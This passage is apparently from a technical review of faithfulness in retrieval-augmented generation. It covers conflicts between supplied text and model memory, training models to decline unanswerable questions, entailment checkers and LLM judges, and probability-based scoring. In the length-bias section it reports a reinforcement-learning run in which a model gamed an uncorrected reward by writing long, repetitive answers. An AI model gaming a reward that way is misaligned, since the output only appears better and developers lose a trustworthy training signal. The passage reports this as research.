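Allowing a model to use its own knowledge does little by itself. With that permission, Qwen still answered correctly with only 8.2% of the wrong contexts, on questions it could answer from memory. When Pham Van and Tran had it first note which supplied facts it could confirm or contradict, the figure rose to 67.0%. Their full system also attaches a confidence to each note and uses the operator's estimate of $\pi$. It scored 45.3 overall, against 29.4 for the best existing method, but gained nothing where the model lacked the knowledge. Few operators know how often their documents are wrong, though they could check a sample.

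The size of the disagreement between the text and a model's memory is a poor guide to which one to trust. A method called AdaCAD relies more on the text the more the text changes the model's predictions. When Llama 3.1 8B was given wrong text, the size of this change was almost the same whether the model's own answer was right (0.375) or not (0.367). When the text was wrong but the model could answer from memory, AdaCAD gave a wrong answer 69.7% of the time. The unmodified model did so 19.9% of the time, mostly because it declined to answer.

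*IRB* (2026) reports more encouraging results. When retrieval failed, leading models that had the right answer stored mostly kept to it, and reasoning models were the most reliable. However, retrieval in that test seems to have failed mainly by missing the needed documents, which is probably easier for a model to handle than being given false ones.

### Stating the policy in the prompt

Developers can use an instruction to set whether the supplied text prevails. Jeripity Venkata paired each of 100 questions with a false sentence and gave them to five models with two instructions. One was to use only the document. The other was to use the model's own knowledge, with a warning that the document might contain errors.

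With the first instruction, all five models followed the false sentence essentially 100% of the time. With the second, the rate fell to 6.1% for GPT-5.5, 7.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 11.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It fell less for Llama 4 Maverick, to 50.6%, and DeepSeek V3, to 70.8%. The subject's popularity still mattered. DeepSeek V3 followed the false sentence for 76.5% of obscure subjects and 39.4% of popular ones.

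Neither instruction asked models to weigh the document against their own knowledge, though. The second told them to disregard the document, and every document was false, so a model that ignored all documents would have done perfectly. The experiment therefore measures how well models follow instructions more than how well they judge when to trust a document. Wu and colleagues came closer to testing judgment with a prompt that asked GPT-4 to consider the document but use "reasonable judgment". GPT-4 followed the document less often than it did under a strict prompt, and its reliance on the document fell more steeply as its confidence in its own answer rose.

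Jeripity Venkata suggests that asking models to check unverified sources against their own knowledge might partly protect against planted text, but the study does not show that this works against a determined attacker.

### When the text doesn't contain the answer

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines supplied text as sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question, whether or not that answer is true. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to tell which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the text sufficient. Given these criteria and one worked example, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels in 93% of 115 difficult cases.

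In the roughly 52 cases where the text was insufficient, five models declined 50% to 73% of the time and gave wrong answers 15% to 40% of the time. Joren and colleagues also warn that documents make models less willing to decline. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question without documents and 18.6% with them. This drop is less alarming than it sounds, because the figures appear to come from FreshQA, a set of questions about changing facts. The documents were sufficient for 77.4% of those questions, so a model that answered perfectly from the documents alone would have declined about 23%.

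A model that declines whenever the text is insufficient also withholds correct answers. On larger benchmarks, leading models answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly, sometimes by guessing right on yes-or-no questions and sometimes by combining a partial answer in the text with stored knowledge. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's confidence in its answer, and had the model decline only when the combined score fell below a chosen threshold. Among the questions the models did answer, this raised the share answered correctly by 2% to 10%.

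Their attempt to train a model to decline questions when the text was insufficient failed. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 2,000 examples, replacing the answer with "I don't know" in 400 that had insufficient text. On Musique, a set of multi-step questions, the model then declined 2.2% of questions, down from 11.8% before training, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%.

Song and colleagues had more success with Trust-Align. They took about 10,000 questions from three existing datasets, searched for documents, and mixed relevant and irrelevant ones to make about 70,000 inputs. For unanswerable cases, they chose documents that resembled the useful ones but supported no part of the reference answer, and the preferred output was a fixed refusal. For answerable cases, GPT-4 combined the reference claims into an answer with citations.

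The rejected outputs came from a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, which made errors on about 40,000 of the inputs. The errors included answering when it should have refused, refusing when it should have answered, getting the answer wrong, and citing sources badly. Song and colleagues kept the worst half, which gave 19,000 preference pairs for DPO.

The models needed unanswerable cases in their training data to learn to refuse. In one test set, the documents supported an answer to 64% of the questions, but models trained without unanswerable cases answered 100% of them. With those cases included, Llama 2 7B answered 65.3% and Llama 3 8B answered 56.4%. A combined score for answering and refusing correctly rose from 39 to about 66 out of 100, so the models still didn't always refuse the right questions. They also refused some questions they could have answered. Llama 3.2 3B answered 89.0% of the answerable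 questions after Trust-Align, compared with 98.7% after a rival method that rarely taught it to refuse.

The labels are a more likely explanation than the preference pairs for why this worked and the Mistral experiment didn't. Plain supervised fine-tuning on the Trust-Align data produced nearly the same refusal scores as DPO. About 55% of the Musique questions that Joren and colleagues tested had insufficient text. If their training sample was similar, roughly 1,100 of its 2,000 examples had insufficient text, but only 400 of those had "I don't know" as the target. The other 700 would have taught the model to answer anyway. Longpre and colleagues found the same problem when they trained models on passages that often lacked the answer.

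In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) also conclude that developers can train models to refuse selectively. They tested more than 30 models on deliberately flawed documents. Even leading models were right less than half the time about whether to refuse on tasks with several documents, and neither larger models nor longer reasoning helped.

### When the documents disagree

When sources disagree, the right response depends on why. The question may have a single right answer if two pages give different figures because one is out of date. But if two articles argue for and against identity checks on social media, the answer should present both sides.

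Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, tested seven models on 5,781 cases of both kinds. In cases with a right answer, the best results were 68.0% for conflicts over time, 61.5% for misinformation and 44.3% for conflicts that required several steps of reasoning. The strongest models tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, are about a year old.

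Models also favored whichever document came first. When documents described different things with the same name, the first accounted for 69.0% of the measured influence on Llama 3.1 8B's answers, even though each case had about three documents. Shuffling the documents didn't solve the problem. A model can score well on faithfulness despite this bias. On questions with opposing viewpoints, the documents supported 92.5% of GPT-OSS-20B's claims, but the model still drew on them unevenly.

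Another approach is to show the conflict to a person. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) describes a system that compares each newly uploaded passage with similar ones already in the collection. If a judging model finds a contradiction, the user can keep either version, keep both, or write a replacement. The system checks again when it answers a question and displays any remaining conflicts as warnings beside the answer.

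In a test with altered copies of documents, the check at upload cut the share of affected questions where the altered text reached the model from 85% to 18%, assuming a simulated user who always resolved true conflicts correctly. The altered value rarely appeared in answers even without the check (3.5%, against 0.5% with it). The main harm was that the model declined to answer more often. The improvements in accuracy were too small to be statistically clear.

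The judging model found 67.4% of real contradictions between Wikipedia passages. The complete check would have caught 59.5%, because some pairs were worded too differently to reach the model. In the document test, it typically missed pairs that differed in only one name or number, as two passages would if one gave the wrong drug dose.

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing through the Conflict*, instead add signals to the model's input that estimate whether the text is on topic, whether it is factually consistent, and whether the model could answer without it. They report that misleading text then overrode the model's knowledge 29.3 percentage points less often. But when Pham Van and Tran ran this method on GRACE, it scored 17.0, while the unmodified Llama model scored 27.5, so the gains may not carry over to other kinds of conflict.

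### Practical options

One system can use both policies if the prompt states which one applies. For example, the prompt can tell the model to use only the supplied text when summarizing a contract, but to weigh the pages when answering a health question from web pages. The training data should make the same distinction and include unanswerable questions under each policy. Every unanswerable question needs a target answer that fits its policy, since a few hundred refusals among many examples of guessing may have no effect.

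When the text conflicts with what the model knows, the model can report what the text says and state its doubts separately. In the olanzapine case, it could write that the page gives a maximum of 300 mg, then add, in a sentence marked as its own knowledge, that this is far above the usual dose and that the reader should check it. The first sentence is faithful under the strictest definition, and the second may prevent an overdose. Whoever scores the training data has to allow such warnings. A rule like the one in ConFiQA, which fails any response that also mentions the original answer, would train the model to omit them.

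## Checking each sentence with a separate model

People are too slow to check every sentence of the thousands of answers in a training set, so developers use an *entailment checker*, a separate model that estimates whether a passage supports a statement.

The iPhone answer in the paper by Li and colleagues is short enough to check by hand. According to the passages, Steve Jobs announced the phone at a conference in San Francisco on January 9, 2007, and Apple released it in the United States on June 29. The model's answer, slightly shortened, has three sentences:

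1. The first iPhone came out on June 29, 2007.
2. It was a revolutionary device that combined a smartphone, a music player and a camera in one stylish device.
3. The iPhone was a game-changer and paved the way for today's smartphones.

### From an answer to a score

The check starts by splitting the answer into sentences, which Li and colleagues do by cutting at every full stop, question mark and exclamation mark. That works here, but without exceptions it would also cut after "Dr." or the initials in a name.

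The next step is to replace pronouns, because the checker receives each sentence on its own. For example, "It was a revolutionary device" becomes "The first iPhone was a revolutionary device". This step may matter less than expected. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 to make test statements stand alone, and no checker's average score changed by more than 0.3 points. Perhaps most of the statements already made sense alone.

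The next step is to choose which passages to compare with the sentence. AlignScore, a widely used checker, splits long documents into chunks of about 350 tokens, compares the sentence with every chunk and keeps the highest score (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024, *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*). The iPhone passages would fit into one chunk.

The entailment test usually has three possible results: the passage supports the sentence, contradicts it, or does neither. A faithfulness check has to count "neither" as a failure. The passages support sentence 1, although they give that date only for the United States. They call the iPhone a smartphone but mention no music player, camera or revolution, so they neither support nor contradict sentence 2. The same is true of sentence 3.

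The last step combines the verdicts. If $s_i$ is the score of sentence $i$ and the answer has $n$ sentences, the two common choices are

$$\text{average} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i \qquad\qquad \text{minimum} = \min_i s_i$$

The iPhone answer has sentence scores of 1, 0 and 0, so its average is 0.33 and its minimum is 0. Seven more supported sentences would raise the average to 0.8 without removing the praise. The minimum would stay at 0, but it is very sensitive to the checker's mistakes. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of supported sentences, and its errors are independent, a fully supported ten-sentence answer passes about 60% of the time. Training on single sentences doesn't require a combined score.

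### Sentences or smaller claims

Sentence 2 contains about five claims: that the iPhone was revolutionary, a smartphone, a music player, a camera and stylish. The passages support one of them. Sentence 1 contains one claim and sentence 3 contains two, so the passages support two of the eight claims in total, and the answer scores 0.25 by claims and 0.33 by sentences. The difference can be much larger, since a sentence with four correct details and one invented one scores 0 as a sentence and 0.8 by claims. Only scoring by claims shows which detail is wrong.

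Splitting a sentence into claims can also hide errors. "Sales fell because the factory closed" becomes "sales fell" and "the factory closed". A report may support both claims without connecting them, so the check misses the invented cause. Another model normally writes the claims, and it can drop a qualification or add a mistake. The score also depends on how finely that model splits the text. If "stylish" had become "sleek" and "stylish", as in the full answer, the iPhone score would have been two out of nine.

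Si and colleagues also tested splitting each statement into claims and accepting it only if every claim passed. Average scores changed by at most half a point. This suggests that splitting does little for the accuracy of the overall verdict, but the test didn't measure whether it helps locate errors. For training, sentences have the practical advantage that a developer can replace a whole sentence in an answer, whereas a claim often doesn't correspond to any single stretch of text.

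### What the checkers compute

Li and colleagues measure faithfulness with two checkers. One is an 11-billion-parameter version of T5 that Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues fine-tuned in *TRUE* (2022) on text pairs labeled as entailed, contradicted or neutral. It takes the document and the generated text together as input, and its score is the probability it assigns to "entailed". A score of 0.7 is therefore the model's confidence that the document entails the text, not the share of the text that has support.

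Honovich and colleagues tested how often this checker ranked a consistent text above an inconsistent one. Across nine datasets, it did so 81.5% of the time on average, compared with 76.8% for a smaller version of T5 and 50% for guessing. The ranking was less reliable for documents longer than about 200 words.

The other checker, AlignScore, has only 355 million weights and was trained on 4.7 million examples from seven language tasks. To score a complete answer, it takes each sentence's highest score against any chunk of the supplied text and averages these scores. Wang and colleagues found that tiny changes could mislead it. Given a passage that put the Blue Ridge Mountains at "about 2,000 ft", AlignScore gave 0.98 to a sentence with "2,000 ft" and 0.02 to the same sentence with "2000 ft". It also gave 0.97 to a sentence that misspelled Marie Louise as "Mari Louze". Retraining on about a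 tenth as much data, cleaned and supplemented with altered names and numbers, raised the "2000 ft" score to 0.86 and lowered the "Mari Louze" score to 0.44.

The two checkers can give opposite rankings of the same methods. On ConFiQA, the benchmark of altered facts, Li and colleagues compared a fine-tuned model using beam search with one using context-aware decoding, which favors words that the documents make more likely. Context-aware decoding scored higher than beam search on AlignScore (77.5 against 66.0) but lower on T5 (52.8 against 62.9). An improvement on one checker should therefore be confirmed with at least one other.

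HHEM, a small checker from the company Vectara, also takes a passage and a generated text and returns a number from 0 (unsupported) to 1 (supported). General language models can also be prompted to judge whether a document supports a statement. They need no special training and can generate explanations for their verdicts, but they cost more. Si and colleagues paid $15.30 to check 1,200 statements with GPT-5.2 and about $0.10 with their own 8-billion-weight checker, FaithLens. At those rates, checking 100,000 sentences would cost roughly $1,300 with GPT-5.2 and $8 with FaithLens.

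### Agreement with human labels

Much of the evidence on checkers comes from RAGTruth, a dataset by Niu and colleagues. *LettuceDetect* (2025) describes it as 18,000 outputs from six models, which answered questions, summarized news and wrote business reviews from structured data. Human annotators marked the exact words that lacked support and noted whether they contradicted the source or added to it. In one example, an answer gives "highest 75%" where the source has "lowest 75% or highest 25%". The official measure compares the characters marked by annotators with those marked by a detector, according to *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026).

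Most other tests ask only for a yes or no and report an F1 score. If $P$ is the share of flagged items that really lack support and $R$ is the share of unsupported items that the checker flags, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

*Macro-F1* averages this score with the equivalent score for supported items. Si and colleagues used it on a cleaned version of LLM-AggreFact, which combines 11 labeled datasets including RAGTruth, and on HoVer, whose statements require combining several facts:

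| Checker | RAGTruth | HoVer | Average of all 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 83.6 | 73.3 | 75.6 |
| MiniCheck (7 billion weights) | 86.9 | 74.9 | 80.7 |
| FaithLens (8 billion weights) | 86.8 | 82.9 | 86.4 |
| GPT-4o | 81.8 | 73.6 | 76.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.1 | 82.6 | 83.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 89.2 | 82.9 | 86.1 |

A small specialized checker can thus match a much larger general model, at least on data like this. But scores vary a lot around the averages, and AlignScore got only 45.7 on one set of news summaries.

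Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) report much weaker results in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*. On the question-answering part of RAGTruth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge had an F1 of only 0.617. It caught 86% of the unsupported answers, but 52% of the answers it flagged were supported according to the human labels. Part of the difference comes from the choice of measure. The judge's macro-F1, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.74, because supported answers are much more common and it did better on those. Chen and colleagues also scored whole answers, where a single wrong verdict on a sentence is enough to fail the answer.

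TRIVIA+, a harder test, contains 3,224 answers with source texts of up to 94,000 characters. Annotators labeled each sentence, and the strictest label determined the verdict on the whole answer. The same judge scored 0.694 on this test. Its F1 fell from about 0.72 on sources of up to 5,000 characters to 0.62 on longer ones, while a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter detector fell from above 0.70 to 0.50. People also struggle with long sources. Individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, so up to six labeled each answer.

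Two other results from Chen and colleagues suggest that easy tests can make detectors look better than they are. The fine-tuned detector reached an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval, where a model had written wrong answers on request, but no more than 0.67 on errors that models had made naturally. When a language model's verdicts replaced the human labels in TRIVIA+, the F1 of a judge that had seen a few examples rose from 0.692 to 0.929, but the higher figure mostly measures how well language models agree with each other. FaithBench is much harder because it selects summaries on which popular detectors disagreed, and even the best detectors reached only about 50% accuracy on it.

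Some apparent mistakes by checkers are mistakes in the labels. Honovich and colleagues examined 80 cases that their three best methods all got wrong, and the human label was wrong in 35 of them, compared with 10 in a random sample of 100 cases. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) compares RAGTruth with a revised set of labels, which marks at least one unsupported passage in 676 outputs that the original annotators had passed. Among the newly marked errors, the most common were statements more general than their source (39%), and another 25% were errors in numbers or logic. In one case, the source reported that 100 people had fallen ill, 95 passengers and 5 crew, but the model wrote 100 passengers and 5 crew. Some of the answers labelled as supported that Claude seemed to flag wrongly may therefore contain real errors.

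Labels can also measure something other than what a developer wants to measure. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) examines benchmarks that are supposed to measure factual correctness but whose labels measure support from a reference. One source of such labels had a false-positive rate of 52.9%. Removing the extra details from the answers cut the rate to 23.2%, so many of the flagged answers had contained correct information that the reference lacked, and flagging them would have been right under a text-only policy.

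### Evidence in several places

Suppose the iPhone answer had mentioned that the phone went on sale almost six months after its announcement. The two dates together support this, but if they are in different chunks, neither chunk is enough, and a checker that keeps only the best single chunk will probably reject a correct sentence. This weakness may partly explain AlignScore's low result on HoVer, although GPT-4o did no better, and combining facts is hard even when the checker has them all at once.

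Giving the checker all the passages at once avoids the problem but makes the input longer, which lowers accuracy. A reasonable compromise is to join the two or three chunks most relevant to the sentence. Developers could then send any sentence that still fails to a stronger model with the full text.

### Vague sentences and sentences without claims

The passages fully support the sentence "The iPhone is a product made by Apple", but it doesn't answer the question. Entailment checkers pass such sentences because they test only for support. If the sentence scores are averaged, these sentences can also offset the low score of a made-up claim, which is another reason to score usefulness separately.

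Checkers can also wrongly reject sentences that make no claim about the subject. Honovich and colleagues found that checkers had rejected personal remarks, such as "I've never heard of stamps", in 10 of the 62 dialogue responses they analyzed. Checkers may wrongly reject refusals and warnings too. No passage entails the sentence "The documents do not give a maximum dose", and a warning that 300 mg of olanzapine looks far too high fails any check against a page that gives 300 mg. Such sentences need an exemption or a separate rule.

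### A high score with no documents

*Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Bal and Puhan, May 2026) compared five ways of finding documents for 250 biomedical questions. It reported faithfulness scores between 0.893 and 0.902 for answers written with documents, and 0.978 for answers GPT-4o-mini wrote without any.

The metric, from the DeepEval evaluation toolkit, counted a claim as faithful unless it contradicted the supplied text, so answers written without any text had nothing to contradict. Bal and Puhan recognize the result as an artefact and point to a second metric, which measures how directly an answer addresses its question. On that metric, the answers without documents scored 0.287 and the others scored 0.658 to 0.701.

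The artefact also affects scores for answers that did have documents. This metric would give the iPhone answer a perfect 1.0, since nothing in the passages contradicts the praise. Because the metric overlooks additions, the uniformly high scores can't show that the prompt, which told the model to use only the documents, suppressed hallucination, though Bal and Puhan take them as a sign that it did. GPT-4o-mini also both wrote and judged the answers, so it may have favored its own.

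### Judges that trust their own knowledge

When a language model is used as a judge, its knowledge from training can override the text it is supposed to judge by. In *Judging Against the Reference* (January 2026), Lee, Hwang and colleagues tested 13 judges on questions from four datasets. Each judge received a question, a reference answer and a one-sentence candidate answer, and had to decide whether the candidate was correct according to the reference.

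Lee and colleagues then replaced the reference with a wrong answer, either a random one of the same type or a plausible one written by GPT-5. The judge model should then accept a candidate that repeats the wrong reference and reject the originally correct one. For a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, they changed the reference from Shere Khan to Bing Russell. GPT-4o rejected a candidate that named Russell, on the grounds that the answer should be Shere Khan.

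The effect was strongest on SciQ, a set of science questions, with random replacements. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts:

| Judge | Original reference | Replaced reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0 | 36.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0 | 85.2 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 |

GPT-4o scored 49.8% because it rejected most candidates, not because it was guessing. It correctly failed 85.5% of the candidates that didn't match the new reference but passed only 14.0% of those that did. Plausible replacements lowered its accuracy less, from 99.1% to 77.1%. On one of the other datasets, Lee and colleagues report that when the replacement was the judge's own wrong answer to the question, judges were about as accurate as with the original reference. The judges' own beliefs therefore seem to cause the errors, rather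 than general trouble with the task.

Prompts helped only a little. Telling GPT-4o to rely solely on the reference reduced its drop on SciQ from 48.7 points to 34.1, while asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2. Lee and colleagues conclude that greater capability doesn't remove the weakness, but GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset. Training a model to reason isn't enough by itself, since the reasoning version of Qwen3 4B, a small model, lost 40 points on SciQ.

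These judges compared short answers and did not check sentences against passages, so the effect may differ in size for entailment. A full passage gives a judge more reason to accept an odd claim than a bare name does. Even so, GPT-4o would be a risky choice for scoring answers to ConFiQA, where the faithful answer is false by design, because a judge that relies on its own knowledge would reward the model for ignoring the text. A developer can test for this by altering a few dozen passages and writing two sentences for each, one that follows from the altered passage and one that follows from the original. Given the altered passage, the judge should accept only the first sentence.

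## Scoring each sentence with the model's own probabilities

A separate checker is one more model to choose, run and test. Some training methods instead use the probabilities that the language model itself assigns to a sentence. A passage should make its own facts easier to predict, so these probabilities should reflect what the passage supports.

### Three scores

GenDiE, the training method that Li and colleagues propose, scores a sentence by its average log-probability. Let $q$ be the question, $D$ the supplied passages, $h$ the earlier sentences of the answer, and $a$ a new sentence with $n$ tokens. The score is

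$$S(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P(a_t \mid q, D, h, a_{<t})$$

The passages are part of the input, but the formula doesn't test whether they made any difference.

GenDiE also has a *loss-reduction ratio*, which filters its first batch of training data. The loss $L$ here is the average log-probability with its sign reversed, and the ratio compares the loss with and without the passages:

$$R = \frac{L_{\text{with}} - L_{\text{without}}}{L_{\text{without}}}$$

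A ratio of −0.5 means the passages halve the loss. Li and colleagues compute both losses on the earlier sentences and the new sentence together.

Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CTRL-RAG*, use a score called *evidential contribution* as a reward in reinforcement learning. They take a complete answer $y$, remove one supporting document at a time, recompute the log-probability of the answer, and keep the largest drop:

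$$E(y) = \log P(y \mid q, D) - \min_{d \in D^+} \log P(y \mid q, D \setminus \{d\})$$

Here $D^+$ is the set of supporting documents, which someone has to label in advance, and $D \setminus \{d\}$ is all the documents except $d$. This log-probability is the sum of every token's contribution, not an average. A developer can also compute it for one sentence by adding up only that sentence's tokens.

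### An example with invented figures

Suppose a model scores three sentences about the iPhone. One gives the release date, which is in the passages. Another is praise that the passages don't support. The last states that Apple makes the iPhone, which the passages support but the model knows anyway. The log-probabilities in this table are invented, and each is an average per token:

| Sentence | With the text | Without the text | Difference | Loss-reduction ratio |
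|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported date | −0.20 | −0.90 | 0.70 | −0.78 |
| Unsupported praise | −0.15 | −0.16 | 0.01 | −0.06 |
| Supported, well-known fact | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.01 | −0.17 |

Plain probability ranks the praise above the date, because such praise is common and a particular date is hard to predict. The difference corrects this, since the passages make the date much more probable and barely affect the praise. However, the difference is no larger for the well-known fact than for the praise, even though the passages fully support the fact.

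The loss-reduction ratio separates the well-known fact from the praise, because a drop of 0.01 is a larger share of a smaller loss. But the ratio is unreliable when the loss is very small. If a sentence's loss fell from 0.02 to 0.01, the ratio would be −0.5, even though a change that small could easily be noise.

Including the earlier sentences also makes the ratio less sensitive to the new sentence. Suppose the earlier sentences have 60 tokens, with an average loss of 0.30 with the passages and 0.90 without, and each new sentence has 20 tokens. The ratio is then −0.69 for the date and −0.63 for the praise, so most of the gap between them disappears. With other figures, the order can reverse.

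If each sentence has ten tokens and a single document accounts for the whole difference, the sentence with the date has an evidential contribution of 7, and the other two have 0.1 each. Tan and colleagues give no reward for a contribution of 1 or less. They report that over 95% of the answers scoring below 1 in their training data contained nothing recognizable from the supporting documents. This justifies ignoring low scores, but it doesn't show that answers with high scores are fully supported.

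Since at least 2021, researchers have scored complete summaries by comparing their probabilities with and without the source. *ConSens* (2025) applies this method to answers and leaves out words that also appear in the question, since the model can predict those words with or without the documents.

### Can training turn probability into a measure of support?

A sentence can be probable for many reasons other than support from the supplied text. Li and colleagues take their definition of the score from a 2024 paper on text ranking by Zhang and colleagues, and they concede that the model "lacks sufficient self-scoring capability" at the start. They therefore train it until its probabilities do measure support, using pairs of one better and one worse sentence that share the same question, passages and earlier sentences. Training makes the better sentence more probable and also rewards the model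 for giving it higher odds than the worse one. If this worked perfectly, unsupported sentences would become improbable, and a low score would be a warning sign.

Even then, the score would partly depend on wording. A perfectly faithful model still divides its probability among all the ways of stating a supported fact. If there are five equally good wordings, each can have a probability of at most 0.2. That alone lowers the average log-probability of a ten-token sentence by 0.16 per token, which is more than the gap between the date and the praise. Subtracting the sentence's score without the supplied text removes much of this effect, because an unusual wording is usually improbable with or without the text.

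The training pairs may also teach the model something other than whether the passages support a sentence. In GenDiE's first round, the better sentence comes from a reference answer written by a person, and the model writes the worse one without seeing the passages, so it could learn to tell them apart by style. In later rounds, the score determines which of two sentences counts as better. If it ranks fluent praise above a correct date, training will reinforce that ranking.

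Li and colleagues did not compare their sentence scores with human labels. They found that using the T5 checker to choose the pairs produced a similarly faithful model, but this compares trained models and doesn't directly measure how accurate the scores are.

### How well the scores match human labels

Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, tested several such scores on RAGTruth, the dataset in which people marked unsupported words. The test set had 1,591 sentences, of which 213 contained an unsupported part. Six language models scored the sentences, and none of them had written the answers. The table shows how often each method ranked a random supported sentence above a random unsupported one. The first three rows use Qwen2.5 14B, the largest of the six models:

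| Method | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Average log-probability with the text | 65.7% |
| Difference with and without the text | 74.5% |
| Largest drop from removing one part of the text | about 71% |
| General entailment model | 72.1% |
| AlignScore | 79.1% |
| MiniCheck | 83.1% |
| Language model as judge (14 billion weights) | 85.3% |

Bouke reports the first row as perplexity, which ranks sentences the same way as GenDiE's score. The third row is similar to evidential contribution, but it averages over tokens and removes each of five parts of the text in turn, without labels for which parts matter.

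The difference ranked more pairs correctly than plain probability did for all six models. With Llama 3.1 8B, whose base version GenDiE starts from, plain probability ranked 62.6% of pairs correctly and the difference ranked 72.1%. This is good evidence that plain probability is a weak measure of support before GenDiE's training, but it doesn't show how much that training improves it. The test may also be harder than GenDiE's own task, because it compares sentences from different answers, while GenDiE compares two candidates for the same place in one answer.

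Probability did even worse in a study where each model scored its own complete answers. *LUMINA* (Yeh, Li and Mallick, 2025) found that perplexity ranked 51% of pairs correctly for Llama 2 7B, 45% for Llama 2 13B, 62% for Mistral 7B and 71% for Llama 3 8B. This may be partly because a model tends to write what it considers probable, whether or not the documents support it. Average entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, did better, at 70% to 77%. LUMINA's own method reached 74% to 86%. It compares the model's predictions given the real documents with its predictions given random ones, and adds a measure of how much the prediction changes from layer to layer.

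Averaging over a sentence also hides short errors. In *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (Snel and Oh, 2025), entropy and perplexity identified the first token of an unsupported stretch fairly well, ranking close to 80% of pairs correctly, but did barely better than guessing on later tokens. Once a model has written "game", for instance, "changer" is easy to predict. The typical stretch was six to eight tokens long, so an average includes many unsupported tokens that look normal.

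*Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) exploits the fact that errors come in runs. In RAGTruth, a word that follows an unsupported word is itself unsupported about 90% of the time, compared with 0.6% after a supported word. A network that read the whole sequence of measurements ranked 84.0% of word pairs correctly, compared with 73.0% for a simple classifier that judged each word separately. Language model probabilities contributed little to this result. In one run, the network reached 83.2% using only measurements taken from the text, such as whether a word also appears in the source, and 84.5% with entailment scores and probabilities added.

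Scoring sentences separately helps. When Bouke gave every sentence the score of its whole answer, the difference ranked 69.0% of pairs correctly, down from 74.5% with separate sentence scores. Sentence scores were also better for finding answers that contained an error. Judging each answer by its lowest-scoring sentence ranked 81.4% of answer pairs correctly, compared with 73.6% for the average. Yeh and colleagues found the same problem with whole-answer scores. They had GPT-5 classify 50 unsupported answers that LUMINA had missed, and it attributed 64% of the misses to summaries in which most of the content was supported.

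### Length bias

Evidential contribution favors long outputs, even though it is the difference between two total log-probabilities, which each favor short ones. Every token that the document makes even slightly more probable increases the difference, so a model can get more reward by writing more. When Tan and colleagues trained a model without correcting for this, it soon wrote long, repetitive answers that reached the length limit.

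Dividing by the number of tokens, $T$, kept the answers at the same length but slowed learning considerably. Tan and colleagues therefore divide by the square root:

$$\text{reward}(y) = \frac{E(y)}{\sqrt{T}} \quad \text{if } E(y) > 1, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

With this rule, answers grew longer at first and then settled at a stable length.

The three rules differ in how much another token must contribute to raise the score. Without division, its contribution only has to be positive. Dividing by $T$ means it has to contribute more than the average token so far, which discourages the model from adding useful but less striking details. Dividing by $\sqrt{T}$ lowers that threshold to about half the average.

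A 25-token answer with a contribution of 0.4 per token has a total of 10 and a reward of 2. Adding 75 tokens that contribute 0.3 each raises the reward to 3.25, but if they contribute 0.1 each, the reward falls to 1.75. If the total were divided by $T$ instead, both additions would lower the reward.

The square root weakens the bias towards length without removing it. If every token contributes the same amount, an answer four times as long still earns twice the reward. The cut-off of 1 also favors long answers because it applies before the division. A 150-token answer in which each token gains only 0.01 passes the cut-off with a total of 1.5, although its reward is just 0.12.

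Tan and colleagues also observed that repeated citations in an answer contributed much less than their first mentions, and attributed this to the square root. But the square root scales every token in an answer by the same factor, so it can't explain a difference between two tokens. More likely, a repeated citation is easy to predict from its first appearance, even without the document.

GenDiE averages the log-probabilities of a sentence's tokens, which doesn't directly reward length but can hide an error in a long sentence. Suppose a ten-token sentence contains one invented name with a log-probability of −3, and its other tokens have −0.05 each, for an average of about −0.35. Adding 20 more tokens at −0.05 raises the average to about −0.15 without removing the invented name.

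### Cost and blind spots compared with a checker

Plain probability requires almost no extra computation, because the model calculates it while writing the sentence. The difference requires another pass over the answer without the passages, and evidential contribution requires one pass for each supporting document. These passes are fast because the model can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once. LUMINA, which uses two passes, took less than a second for answers of around 150 tokens.

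Internal scores need only slightly less computation than a good checker, though. Bouke estimates that computing the difference with a model of 1.5 billion weights takes about one forty-seventh of the computation of the 14-billion-weight judge. But MiniCheck needs only about 1.7 times as much computation as the small model, and it ranked 83.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 71.7% for the small model. The stronger arguments for internal scores are that they need no separately trained checker and that removing parts of the text can help locate the evidence. Three annotators checked 120 supported sentences and judged that, in 82.5% of cases, the part whose removal caused the largest drop at least partly supported the sentence.

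The difference is less reliable when the model already knows the fact, as in the example. On a set of mostly biomedical questions with short answers, which a model can often give from memory, it ranked only 60.3% of pairs correctly. Memory is probably not the only cause, because checkers also did poorly there (MiniCheck scored 64.7% and the judge 71.4%) and some of the long source texts had been cut short.

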